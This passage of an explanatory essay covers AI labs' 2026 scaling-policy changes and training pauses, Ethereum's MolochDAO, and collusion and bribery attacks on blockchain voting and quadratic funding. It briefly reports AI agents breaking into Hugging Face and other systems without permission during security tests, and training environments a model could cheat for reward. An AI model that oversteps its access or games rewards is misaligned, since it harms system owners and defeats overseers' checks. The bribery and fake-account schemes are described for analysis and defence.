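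Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

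LessWrong commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about whether the earlier policy's promise was ever meant to hold if rivals carried on. Anthropic describes that policy as applying regardless of what other developers did.

The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also gives other reasons. The capability levels had proved ambiguous. For example, Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards that the most capable models might need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and says it would probably need help from national security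 agencies.

Only some of these reasons involve competition. Competition explains why Anthropic thinks a pause would do no good, but not why it might have had to pause. A company without rivals would still have trouble deciding whether a model had crossed an ambiguous line, and it still couldn't keep out the best state hackers by itself.

Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it either loses the lead or has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can show strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. But it makes no such promise for a close race against at least one careless rival, where the models predict the most danger.

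Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It expected that a long pause would let reckless competitors get ahead, and it gave up the promise without having tried one. That may have been sensible, but if the real game is closer to a stag hunt, giving up early can help bring about the feared outcome. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and rivals that copy each other's commitments could also copy a decision to drop them.

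### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months later, two leading companies did pause some of their training. Both pauses were in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI took these steps after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. It also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored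 models.

After Claude models entered real computer systems without permission during security tests, Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

An earlier slowdown may be better evidence, because no public scandal preceded it. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month after finding it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

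So companies can sometimes delay despite competition. But the summer's pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. The two rivals also paused at around the same time, so neither was paused for long while the other raced ahead. And the break-ins had made carelessness more damaging for the companies responsible, one of the changes that Askell and colleagues expected to help.

In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described AI companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they would lose customers. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

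On 30 November Anthropic went further. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be ruinous. However, one day's share price is weak evidence about what a longer delay would cost.

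Anthropic may also have had time to spare. In September, Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In the model with public information, only the leading team has room to take precautions, and it can take more of them the further ahead it is. A six-week delay by a leader fits that prediction well, but it doesn't show that the company in third place could do the same, or that anyone could stop for a year.

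### Unable to stop, or unwilling

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the problem is as hard as people say. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. All four have said that AI could be a huge danger to humanity. They are also rich, clever, well connected and used to getting difficult things done, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they met and decided that they all wanted one.

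Someone would also have to persuade China's leader, and Grace wonders what exactly would prevent that. Perhaps nobody can contact him, or he wants nothing the others could offer, or he would build AI however dangerous it was to his own country. None of these seems obviously true to her. She complains that people talk about arms races in the abstract when they could be working through the practical obstacles one at a time.

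The best reply came from a LessWrong commenter on *An easy coordination problem*, who distinguished power people own from power they borrow. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can direct enormous resources, but perhaps only while they keep delivering progress in AI. Musk has more control over his companies, but he also depends on investors who expect growth. If one of them tried to stop, the people who lent the power could give it to someone willing to continue. Another commenter added that chief executives have less control over their companies than they like people to think.

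This explains why a chief executive might be unable to stop alone, but it explains less convincingly why the four don't try to stop together. If every leading company paused, investors would have no faster rival to move their money to, although they would still lose the growth they had paid for. Many employees would also welcome a slowdown. More than 1,100 at four leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help make one possible. Even if their power is borrowed, chief executives can still call a meeting or publicly ask governments for a rule that would bind everyone.

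A weak point in Grace's own argument is the assumption that all of them would like to stop. Another reply on LessWrong suggests that they may not. If a company believes that it already knows how to make AI safe, it sees the race mainly as a contest for power. For example, two companies might be able either to settle for half of the world's resources each or to race, with a 49% chance each of getting everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. Racing would give each company an expected 49% of the resources, slightly less than the half it could have for certain. A company would still race if it valued having everything at more than about 2.04 times as much as having half.

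The same commenter describes a developer who is sure that a particular rival's AI would turn on humanity. That developer might race even if its own AI had a 50% chance of doing the same, because it thinks losing to the rival would be worse. It is partly trapped by its opinion of the rival, so evidence that the rival was careful might free it.

We can distinguish an actor who cannot stop from one who prefers not to by asking whether they would accept a binding agreement that made everybody else stop too. A trapped company would sign because it prefers mutual restraint to the race, so a company that refused even a perfectly enforced agreement would be racing because it wanted to.

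Amodei's answer depends on how much restraint is proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, which is the reasoning of someone in a multipolar trap. But he also thinks AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, which would be reasons to continue even if everyone else agreed to stop. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

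Amodei does want a slower race, and Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down in September. They at least say that they would slow down if others did, but saying so commits them to little until somebody offers them specific terms.

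The distinction also matters because both kinds of actor can be in the same race. One strong developer that prefers to continue can trap several others that would gladly stop, since they would have to stop without any assurance from the one they fear most. Better communication among the willing developers won't solve this, so they would need some way to compel the holdout to stop, or a large enough lead to slow down while it continues.

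## How the idea passed between rationalists and Ethereum

There is written evidence of who read whom among the rationalists and the Ethereum researchers. Without it, the two groups might seem to have reached similar views independently, since anyone who studies game theory will run into coordination failures. Ethereum developers read Alexander's essay, and some of them named an organisation after its demon. Ethereum's ideas also appeared on rationalist websites, but they seem to have drawn much less attention there.

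### First contacts

In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Buterin (2016) argued that the two fields share the basic problem of trying to control something clever with simple rules that are hard to change. (X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. In both fields, the smarter agents may follow the rules exactly while defeating their purpose.

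That summer's example was The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) recounts that it raised $150 million in a month and then lost $50 million to a hacker who exploited errors in its code. Buterin pointed out that a rescue was possible only because The DAO's rules put a long delay on every action. He thought AI researchers could learn from such delays, and from the practice of having separate teams do overlapping work so that the others catch what one team misses.

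In the other direction, Buterin borrowed the "values handshake" from a short story by Alexander. Two agents that can read each other's source code agree to pursue the average of their goals. Such agents can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player in the earlier table uses a program that cooperates only with programs that would do the same. Both players earn 3. A player who rewrites their program to defect earns 2 instead of 4, because the other program reads the change and defects too. Buterin thought a DAO might let a human institution commit itself in a similar way.

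In the essay, Buterin credits Jaan Tallinn with proposing research into blockchains as a way to solve global coordination problems and thanks him for comments on a draft, though he does not mention Moloch. Tallinn co-founded Skype and two existential risk organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. According to *Estonian Skype Founder Jaan Tallinn Wants to Save the World with Blockchain*, The Blockchain's summary of a Telegraph interview, Tallinn came to believe after reading *Meditations on Moloch* that blockchains could solve the tragedy of the commons.

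Tallinn was impressed that a blockchain lets people agree on a piece of data when nobody has the authority to dictate it. He hoped to apply this to problems such as overfishing and deforestation. One of his ideas was to reward people 20 years later for having done the most good, so that others would expect long-term good deeds to be rewarded. It is unclear how much a shared ledger would help with overfishing, because it can preserve a record of each boat's catch but can't verify that the crew reported the catch honestly.

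The two groups also met in person. In December 2016, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on blockchains (Garfinkel 2017). *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) lists the participants. They included Buterin and his fellow Ethereum researcher Vlad Zamfir, as well as Bostrom and Armstrong, who helped develop the mathematical model of the AI race. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the paper on cooperation between AI companies, also attended. The list is not evidence of what anyone learned. Garfinkel thought the technology might help with some collective action problems that existing institutions cannot solve, but that it was too early to predict effects on the scale of earlier breakthroughs in cryptography.

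### MolochDAO

Moloch became a popular idea in Ethereum largely because of Ameen Soleimani, who ran the blockchain company SpankChain. He launched MolochDAO, a group that pools its members' money and votes on grants, at a conference in Denver on 14 February 2019. The Platform Cooperativism Resource Library (2020) names four other developers: Arjun Bhuptani, James Young, Layne Haber and Rahul Sethuram. The documentation for their code, *Moloch*, cites Alexander's essay as an inspiration and describes the project as an experiment in overcoming the tragedy of the commons.

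The commons here was Ethereum's shared software, a public good that many companies needed but none wanted to pay for alone. Soleimani told the podcast Unchained soon after the launch that 22 members had put in 100 ether each, about $275,000 in total. They wanted above all to speed up Ethereum 2.0, a large upgrade that included the move from miners to validators. Members were donating the money, and MolochDAO tells newcomers not to expect any return.

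It is not clear when Buterin joined. The group's annual report for 2021, MolochDAO (2022), lists him and Joe Lubin, the head of ConsenSys, among the first members. But Soleimani said in the podcast that nobody as senior as Buterin had joined from the Ethereum Foundation, so Buterin may have joined a little later.

Although MolochDAO was named after the dangers of competition, Soleimani also wanted it to help Ethereum compete with other blockchains for programmers. He thought Ethereum was falling behind because its developers insisted on decentralising everything, including their own work. SpankChain had commissioned a report on the upgrade, which described poor coordination between engineers and raised the question of whether one person should be in charge. MolochDAO's first grant proposal was to pay for that report.

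### How ragequit works

MolochDAO kept its rules short, because every extra line of code was another chance to lose everyone's money. A grant under the original rules went through four steps:

1. A member submits a proposal, with a deposit of 10 ether to discourage spam. It says how many new shares the applicant wants and what they offer in return, either ether or work.
2. Members vote for seven days, with one vote per share. A majority of the votes cast is enough, even if only one member votes.
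3. A grace period of another seven days follows. Members who did not vote yes can "ragequit", which means destroying some or all of their shares and taking the same proportion of the bank's ether. Those who voted yes for a proposal that passed must wait.
4. The code creates the new shares. A developer who has received them as a grant can then ragequit to turn them into ether.

Members cannot sell their shares to outsiders, so they can only cash them in by ragequitting. A member who ragequits destroys some fraction of all shares and receives the same fraction of the ether in the bank.

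Suppose ten members have 100 shares each and the bank holds 1,000 ether, which makes each share worth 1 ether. They vote to give a developer 100 new shares. If all ten members stay, each of the 1,100 shares is then worth about 0.91 ether. Every member's holding falls from 100 ether to 90.9, and the developer's shares are also worth 90.9. A dissenter who leaves during the grace period takes out the full 100 ether instead, and the other nine pay for the grant by themselves.

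| Members who leave | Each one takes | Holding of each member who stays | Cost to each member who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.9 ether | 9.1 ether |
| 1 | 100 ether | 90 ether | 10 ether |
| 4 | 100 ether | 85.7 ether | 14.3 ether |
| 6 | 100 ether | 80 ether | 20 ether |

A yes vote becomes more expensive as more people leave, which gives members a reason to avoid proposals that others strongly oppose. If members holding more than two thirds of the shares leave, the code cancels the proposal, so the few who remain don't have to pay the whole cost.

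The same rule protects a minority from theft. Suppose six of the ten members vote to give themselves 9,000 new shares. The other four's combined holding would shrink from 400 ether to 40. If the four ragequit in time, they take their 400 ether with them, and the six have only the 600 they already had. The majority gains nothing as long as the others notice within the two weeks before the code creates the shares.

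But ragequit also makes it easy to free ride. Suppose the developer's software will be worth 20 ether to each member, and anyone can use it, member or not. A member who stays has 90.9 ether and the software, worth 110.9 together, while one who leaves has 100 ether and the software, worth 120. If everyone leaves for this reason, nobody pays for the software and each has only 100 ether, which puts the members back in a prisoner's dilemma.

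The prospect of future dealings might keep members together. A member who leaves gives up their vote on later grants and needs the others' approval to return. Soleimani guessed that coming back would cost more than the person had saved by leaving. He admitted that nobody had tried it, and told Unchained he was not fully confident the whole system would work.

Soleimani also knew that the design would not suit every kind of public funding. Some blockchains pay for development by creating new coins, and he wanted Ethereum to do this eventually. But if that money went into MolochDAO's bank, the members could ragequit and keep it. The right to withdraw makes much less sense for money that belongs to everybody than for money the members contributed themselves.

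### From the Gardener to a toolkit

MolochDAO's founders accepted much of Alexander's diagnosis, but instead of a superintelligent Gardener they prescribed a pool of money that anyone could leave.

MolochDAO's *Whitepaper Postscript* describes how Ethereum itself could help to cause an AI disaster. Smart contracts could lead to an automated global financial system, and that system could lead to an AI that turns the world into a "paper clip machine". The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. For its account of the danger, the group drew on Daniel Schmachtenberger, a speaker and writer on risks to civilisation who connects existential risk with multipolar traps.

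The group's answer was to build systems with plenty of redundancy, even if that made them somewhat less efficient, and to avoid "totalizing/totalitarian abstractions". This is hard to reconcile with putting one machine in charge of the universe, and much closer to the advice Buterin gave AI researchers in 2016.

The postscript also contains two instructions: "First, we must win the race. Second, we must destroy the race." MolochDAO called this a paradox and promised to fund work in both directions. But it gave no test for when the race would be won, so any competitor can adopt the first instruction and postpone the second. The builders of a Gardener could justify the same delay, and so could an AI company that wants to lead the field in order to make it safer.

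The story spread quickly among Ethereum's supporters. Hoffman wrote in *Ethereum*, an essay for the crypto newsletter and podcast Bankless, that Soleimani introduced the story during the 2018–2019 slump in cryptocurrency prices, and that people discussed Alexander's essay for weeks or even months. Hoffman quoted the fish farms, the country of electric shocks and the cancer cells at length, but left out superintelligence and the Gardener. He replaced them with Ethereum, which he called a "coordination mechanism factory", and asked readers to pass the story on to newcomers who had come for the money.

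Some of the game theory was also lost. Hoffman wrote that the better people coordinate, the stronger their incentive to defect becomes. In the fish farm example, though, the incentive stays the same, and in a stag hunt it weakens. He also called smart contracts robots that can't defect, but a contract helps only if it can check what people have done.

Hoffman praised "unstoppable code" as part of the best toolkit for coordination people had ever had. Alexander had feared almost the same thing. Hoffman accepted that bad people could use Ethereum too, but thought very few people set out to do harm.

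Kevin Owocki, who leads Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, also took up the cause. He was already working with Soleimani in 2019 on a proposal to fund Ethereum's development with new coins. The notes for his interview with Bankless (2021) list "Ethereum vs Moloch" as a topic alongside public goods. A funding appeal on Gitcoin traces the idea from Ginsberg to Alexander, and then to an early conversation between Owocki and Soleimani on Bankless. That conversation probably helped popularise the name, but the DAO's documentation had already linked to Alexander's essay. The appeal also lists Schmachtenberger among those who later adopted the Moloch story, so he and the Ethereum developers may have influenced each other.

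The appeal asked for $60,000 to build a new Moloch-style DAO for people who worry about multipolar traps and related problems. It raised only $404 from thirteen people and $649 in matching funds.

MolochDAO's voluntary approach has a more basic limit. Tools like it can help people pay for something they all want, but they do much less to stop someone who profits from harming the rest. A member who leaves MolochDAO takes only their own money, while a fish farmer who leaves the filter pact keeps polluting everyone else's water. The farmers could use a DAO to buy filters, but it would not give them any power over Steve when he switched his off.

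### What the DAO achieved

By the end of 2021, MolochDAO had given away about $1.4 million. It made 31 grants in 2019, averaging $8,800, and 15 in 2021, averaging almost $50,000. The 2021 recipients included Ethereum Cat Herders, whose volunteers and staff manage projects for the network, and Flashbots, which studies how miners profit from choosing and ordering transactions. These are useful results for a small group, but nobody knows how much of the work others would have funded.

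Much of the growth came from the price of ether, which rose from about $115 at the launch to an average of $2,775 in 2021. The group was fairly inactive in 2020 while its savings gained value. A member called Stellar Magnet then proposed a paid team to run the grants, and this team became known as the ReallyBoringGuild. Running costs have averaged 8.6% of the grants programme. The rising price of ether also made proposals expensive, as the 10-ether deposit went from about $1,150 to almost $28,000. In September 2021 the group moved roughly $6 million to a new version of the code, which let non-members apply with a refundable fee of 1 ether.

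MolochDAO's larger effect may have come from others copying it. Soleimani had put "steal this code" at the top of the documentation, and another group, MetaCartel, copied the contract shortly after the launch. A service called DAOhaus later let people set up similar DAOs without writing code.

Outsiders were less impressed. In The Block's *The never ending conversation* (2019), a litigator who liked Ginsberg's poem wrote that it had nothing to do with coordination problems, and guessed that Ginsberg would have laughed or thrown a bottle of mezcal at the wall. The column quotes a promise in MolochDAO's whitepaper to split costs and benefits "equally amongst all participants", but members bear the cost of grants and vote in proportion to their shares, so the largest investors have the most say. The columnist reasonably asked what was new about this arrangement.

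The columnist liked ragequit but pointed out that a charity cannot plan much if its members can withdraw their money at any time. The most serious objection was a legal risk that ragequit, which protects members from each other, would not remove. MolochDAO had no corporate structure, so an American court might treat it as an unincorporated association and let someone who won a case against the group collect the whole sum from a single member.

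The column was less convincing on economics. It questioned why anyone would refuse to invest just because others might benefit more. People might not refuse for that reason, but they would refuse if their own benefit was smaller than the cost, as in the earlier example of the shared pot.

Other DAO projects had more money and did worse. DAOstack, a platform for creating DAOs, sold $30 million of its tokens in 66 seconds in 2018 but had closed by 2023. Davó and colleagues analysed all 92 of its organisations and interviewed six of its main users. Most organisations were small and short-lived. The voting system worked, but the economic incentives meant to support it did not. Users complained about cost, complexity and the power of large token holders.

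Voting fees were one difficulty. They make voting a small public good, because a careful voter improves the decision for everyone but pays the fee alone. Many organisations failed because their members stopped taking part. Davó and colleagues also blame immature technology, the high failure rate of new companies, and the usual turnover in volunteer communities. DAOhaus grew while DAOstack declined, so the failure does not count against every design, but it does suggest that people need a reason to keep taking part, which Ethereum can't supply just by giving them a way to coordinate.

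### Traffic in the other direction

Ethereum's ideas had less influence on rationalists and effective altruists. Buterin's 2016 essay had asked people working on crypto and existential risk to listen to each other. In 2021 the entrepreneur Emerson Spartz reposted it on the EA Forum, calling it important but little known. He offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from crypto to existential risk and got at least 25 upvotes, but the repost drew only three comments.

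Another EA Forum post, *An argument to prioritize positively shaping the development*, argued for blockchain as an effective altruist cause because it might solve coordination problems. Its writer worked in the industry and admitted to having a reason to want the claim to be true.

In the LessWrong post *Hard Problems in Cryptocurrency*, philip_b (2019) shared a newer essay by Buterin and remarked that many rationalists were interested in blockchain. The post, which received no comments, pointed readers to quadratic voting and quadratic funding, which are meant to help groups make decisions and pay for public goods. Meanwhile, Buterin had begun to worry about what happens to such schemes when their users secretly collude.

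## How cooperation breaks voting and funding systems

Buterin was worrying about collusion before quadratic funding existed. In January 2015, half a year before Ethereum went online, he described how a briber could take over the vote in a system meant to help strangers agree on the truth, without spending anything.

### A bribe that costs nothing

In the earlier bet between Alice and Bob, somebody still had to tell the smart contract who had won the bicycle race. SchellingCoin, a scheme then under discussion, would put the question to many voters and pay a reward, P, to everyone who sided with the majority. Each voter does best by voting the way they expect the others to vote, so the game, like the stag hunt, has two equilibria, one where everyone tells the truth and one where everyone lies.

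In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) credits the computer scientist Andrew Miller with finding a way to exploit this. Say Alice lost the race and a briber wants the program to record that she won. He promises P plus a little extra, ε, to everyone who votes "won", but only if the majority votes "lost".

| | You vote "lost" (true) | You vote "won" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "lost"** | P | 0 without the bribe, P + ε with it |
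| **Most others vote "won"** | 0 | P |

Let P be $10 and ε be $1. If most voters tell the truth, you get $11 by lying and $10 by being honest. If most voters lie, you get $10 by lying and nothing by being honest. Lying pays more in both cases, so everyone lies and "won" gets the majority. The briber promised to pay only if "lost" got the majority, so he owes nothing. The voters collect their usual $10, and Bob loses a bet he should have won.

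The voters have to believe the promise. Buterin suggests that the briber could put the money in an Ethereum contract, stake his reputation on paying, or use a trusted escrow service. Smart contracts can help two prisoners cooperate by locking up deposits, but they can also make a stranger's bribe believable. The briber needs to have the money even though he won't spend it if the attack works. With 101 voters, up to 50 could end up on the losing side, so he would have to show that he could pay $550. The attack also assumes that voters hear about the offer and that most of them care only about the money.

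In principle, the voters could take the briber's money and still record the truth, but this arrangement is unstable. If 60 voted honestly and 41 lied, the truth would win and the liars would get $11 each. Each honest voter could then earn an extra dollar by switching, but once ten had switched, the lie would win and nobody would get the bribe. A better defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, makes voters put down large deposits and puts more of that money at risk when the vote is close. The bribe then has to be bigger than the deposit, so only a very rich attacker can make a believable offer.

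The same attack could work on Bitcoin. Miners then earned 25 bitcoins for each block on the winning chain, so an attacker could promise 25.01 per block to anyone who mined on his version if it lost. To replace six blocks, he would need to show that he had about 150 bitcoins, far less than the cost of half the world's mining machines. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived anyway, and guessed that miners might be altruistic enough to make attackers unsure of success. The payoff table also leaves out that miners own expensive machines, which would lose value if people stopped trusting Bitcoin.

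### Quadratic funding and the hundred friends

Three years later, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a way to pay for things that benefit many people a little. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first donor's gift, c₂ the second's, and so on. The donors supply part of the total, and a sponsor or the taxpayer adds the rest as a match.

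To see why this should work, imagine 100 people who each gain slightly more than one cent from every dollar a project spends. Together they gain more than a dollar, so the spending is worthwhile, but no one would give a dollar to get a cent back. Now suppose each has given $1 under the formula. If one of them adds another cent, the project gets about a dollar more, which is worth slightly more than a cent to her, so she gains by giving.

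The same reasoning works for unequal gifts. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, an extra cent from a donor who has given c raises the project's funding by S/√c cents. She therefore stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth only √c/S dollars to her. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors, so giving stops when another dollar for the project is worth one dollar to the whole group, which is the best level of funding.

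The proof assumes that donors are selfish, that they ignore the cost of the match, and that the system can tell one citizen from another. If it can't, one person with $100 can do the following:

| Accounts | Gift from each | Project receives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 2 | $50 | $200 | $100 |
| 10 | $10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula gives the same result in the last row as it would for 100 genuine donors of $1 each. If the donor in that row owns the project, he has turned $100 into $10,000. He can do this with fake accounts or by giving 100 friends a dollar each to donate. Identity checks might catch the fake accounts, but the friends would pass because they are real people.

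In practice the sponsor's money is limited. Gitcoin fixes the size of each matching pool in advance and scales all the matches to fit it, so the cheat's gain comes out of other projects' matches. If the pool holds $10,000 and one honest project also has 100 donors of $1, the cheat's project and the honest one each get $5,000.

### "On Collusion"

In his April 2019 essay "On Collusion", Buterin argued that many schemes for rewarding good work fail in the same way once people can hold several accounts or pay each other for votes. The essay is included in his collection *Proof of Stake*.

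One example was Bihu, a Chinese site that paid authors according to how many of its tokens their upvoters held. A rich user could upvote his own posts from other accounts. If an upvote is worth a millionth of the voter's tokens, someone with a million tokens and ten upvotes a day can pay himself ten tokens a day, however bad his posts are. Bihu tried to prevent this by giving disproportionately large rewards to posts with a lot of support. But very rich users could still supply enough support alone, and others could bribe people to join in.

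Such bribes can look like legitimate financial services. A "staking pool" that "shares dividends" may be paying its customers for their votes. A cryptocurrency exchange could charge no fees and quietly vote with its customers' coins. Someone who owns no voting tokens can borrow some, vote and return them without being exposed to changes in their price.

Counting people instead of tokens requires a way to tell who is a person. Buterin illustrated the problem with pictures of a rack of phones and a site selling accounts. He didn't think passports would solve it, because a hostile government could print millions of fake ones if that became profitable, and governments can deny documents to groups they dislike.

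His main argument uses the example of a writer whose posts help 10,000 people a little. Readers will support her only if sending her a dollar costs them much less than a dollar. If it costs them a cent, an attacker with 10,000 fake accounts can send himself $10,000 for $100. If he can't create the accounts, he can bribe 10,000 real users with a cent or two each and still make a large profit. A subsidy large enough to overcome free riding among strangers therefore also makes collusion very profitable.

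This is why such systems tend towards rule by wealth. If accounts are cheap to create, influence goes to whoever can afford the most of them. Limiting each person to one account doesn't solve this if people can sell their votes, because whoever pays the most then gains the influence. A designer can count coins instead of people, which makes fake accounts pointless but gives the rich the most votes from the start. A system based on coins also can't give extra help to a large group of people who each care a little, because it can't distinguish them from one rich person.

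Buterin thought that some kinds of voting could avoid the problem. On a discussion site, for instance, a panel might check a random sample of posts, reward users whose votes matched its judgment and fine those whose votes didn't. This would make selling a vote expensive. But the system still depends on a trustworthy panel, and only extends that panel's judgment to posts it doesn't check.

Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) had been more pessimistic, arguing that vote buying and coercion threaten every blockchain vote in which people generate their keys on their own computers, no matter what identity checks come first. Buterin thought it was worth trying to build a defence, at least for some uses.

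### How MACI hides a vote

In an ordinary election, the secret ballot protects people from vote buyers, because a voter can take the money and still vote as they like. A public blockchain removes this protection by showing how every account voted. According to PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a survey by a group that develops privacy tools for Ethereum, anyone can already buy and sell voting power in markets on Ethereum.

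People can also collude without paying each other. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyses vote trading on Optimism, a network built on Ethereum that rewards projects for past work. Under quadratic voting, the votes you give a project equal the square root of the tokens you spend on it. Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each, and each cares about a different project. If each voter spends all their tokens on their own project, each project gets 10 votes. If both voters split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets 14.1 votes, about 41% more than projects outside the deal. A hundred voters with a hundred projects could raise each project from 10 votes to 100 by splitting their tokens the same way.

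But each of them could do even better by cheating. The table shows the votes for your own project first and your partner's second.

| | Partner keeps the deal | Partner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the deal** | 14.1, 14.1 | 7.1, 17.1 |
| **You break it** | 17.1, 7.1 | 10, 10 |

Two voters who agree to trade votes face a prisoner's dilemma. If votes are public, they can check on each other and refuse to trade again with a cheat. But if votes are secret and nobody can prove how they voted, they have to trust each other, which makes collusion harder to coordinate.

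Buterin proposed a way to do this in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, better known as MACI. Each voter has a private key, a secret number that signs messages, and a public key that lets other people check the signature. The vote then goes as follows:

1. A smart contract keeps a register of public keys, one for each legitimate voter. Every voter leaves a deposit.
2. Alice signs her choice with her private key, encrypts it so that only the operator of the vote can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
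3. She can also send an encrypted message that replaces her key with a new one. After that, messages signed with the old key have no effect.
4. When voting ends, the operator decrypts the messages in order, ignores the invalid ones and publishes the result. The operator also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the count was correct without seeing the votes.

Suppose a briber offers Alice money to vote for Bob. She can change her key first, vote for Bob with the old key, and show the briber that message. The message is real and is on the blockchain, but it has no effect. She then votes for someone else with her new key. Even if she meant to sell her vote, she couldn't prove that she hadn't changed her key first, so the briber has little reason to pay.

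She could sell the key itself. The buyer would have to replace it before she did, and Buterin put the chance of that at 50%. The buyer could also take her deposit.

MACI still needs an honest operator to protect against collusion. *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, the specification for a working version by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, explains that a dishonest operator can't falsify the result or leave out votes, but can read the votes and could tell a briber who had kept their word. Buterin suggested dividing the job among several people so that cheating would require a number of them to conspire. A later proposal, *Adding anonymization to MACI*, would hide voters' identities even from a dishonest operator, though the operator could still undermine the protection against bribes.

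Someone also has to decide whose keys go on the register. If one person registers a hundred keys, MACI will count a hundred votes.

Buterin pointed out another weakness, which is that a voter's key might be held in a device that only allows changing it to a key the briber knows. A reader of the proposal added that a briber could point a camera at the voter's screen. Buterin replied that most of the benefit would come from stopping bribes that work entirely online, because installing cameras is expensive and a voter could always use another computer.

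*MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a bribe that doesn't require voters to prove how they voted. The briber promises to pay every registered voter if a certain result wins, and the result is public. At $10 each for 1,000 voters, this costs $10,000 if it succeeds, whereas a successful P + ε bribe costs nothing. MACI makes bribery more expensive in this case but can't prevent it.

### Gitcoin's experience

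Gitcoin adopted quadratic funding soon after Buterin and his co-authors proposed it, and struggled with manipulation for years. Its fifth round, in the spring of 2020, had $250,000 in matching funds. In a review that HackerNoon (2020) republished, Buterin reported much larger attempts at collusion than before. Gitcoin was still using accounts on GitHub, a site for programmers, to tell donors apart. Buterin thought better identity checks would be enough for now, but that Gitcoin would eventually need MACI to deal with bribes.

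Secrecy would have a drawback there too, since donors like to tell people what they have supported. Buterin suggested that Gitcoin could publish the total each person gave without revealing which projects received it.

The same round tested negative contributions, which let people pay to reduce a project's match. Buterin had made the mathematical case for them in *Negative votes in quadratic funding*. If a negative contribution enters the formula with a minus sign, $1 against a project with 100 donors of $1 each cuts its total from $10,000 to $9,801. This gives people harmed by collusion a cheap way to fight back.

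Hardly anyone used negative contributions, and they barely affected the results. Some donors disliked the idea so much that they gave money to every project that had received one. Gitcoin later wrote that the experiment "didn't fare well". Buterin had expected trouble from letting people punish each other in public, and many opponents said they would mind less if negative contributions were hidden. Donors may also have had little reason to spend their own money on policing a shared fund, although the review does not test this.

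Fake accounts became a bigger problem as Gitcoin grew. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives figures for four rounds, with estimates based on people checking random samples of accounts.

| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts per 100 estimated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 853 | 83 |
| 12 | 16.4% | 8,100 | 170 |
| 13 | 14.1% | 2,071 | 84 |
| 14 | 22.1% | 16,073 | 162 |

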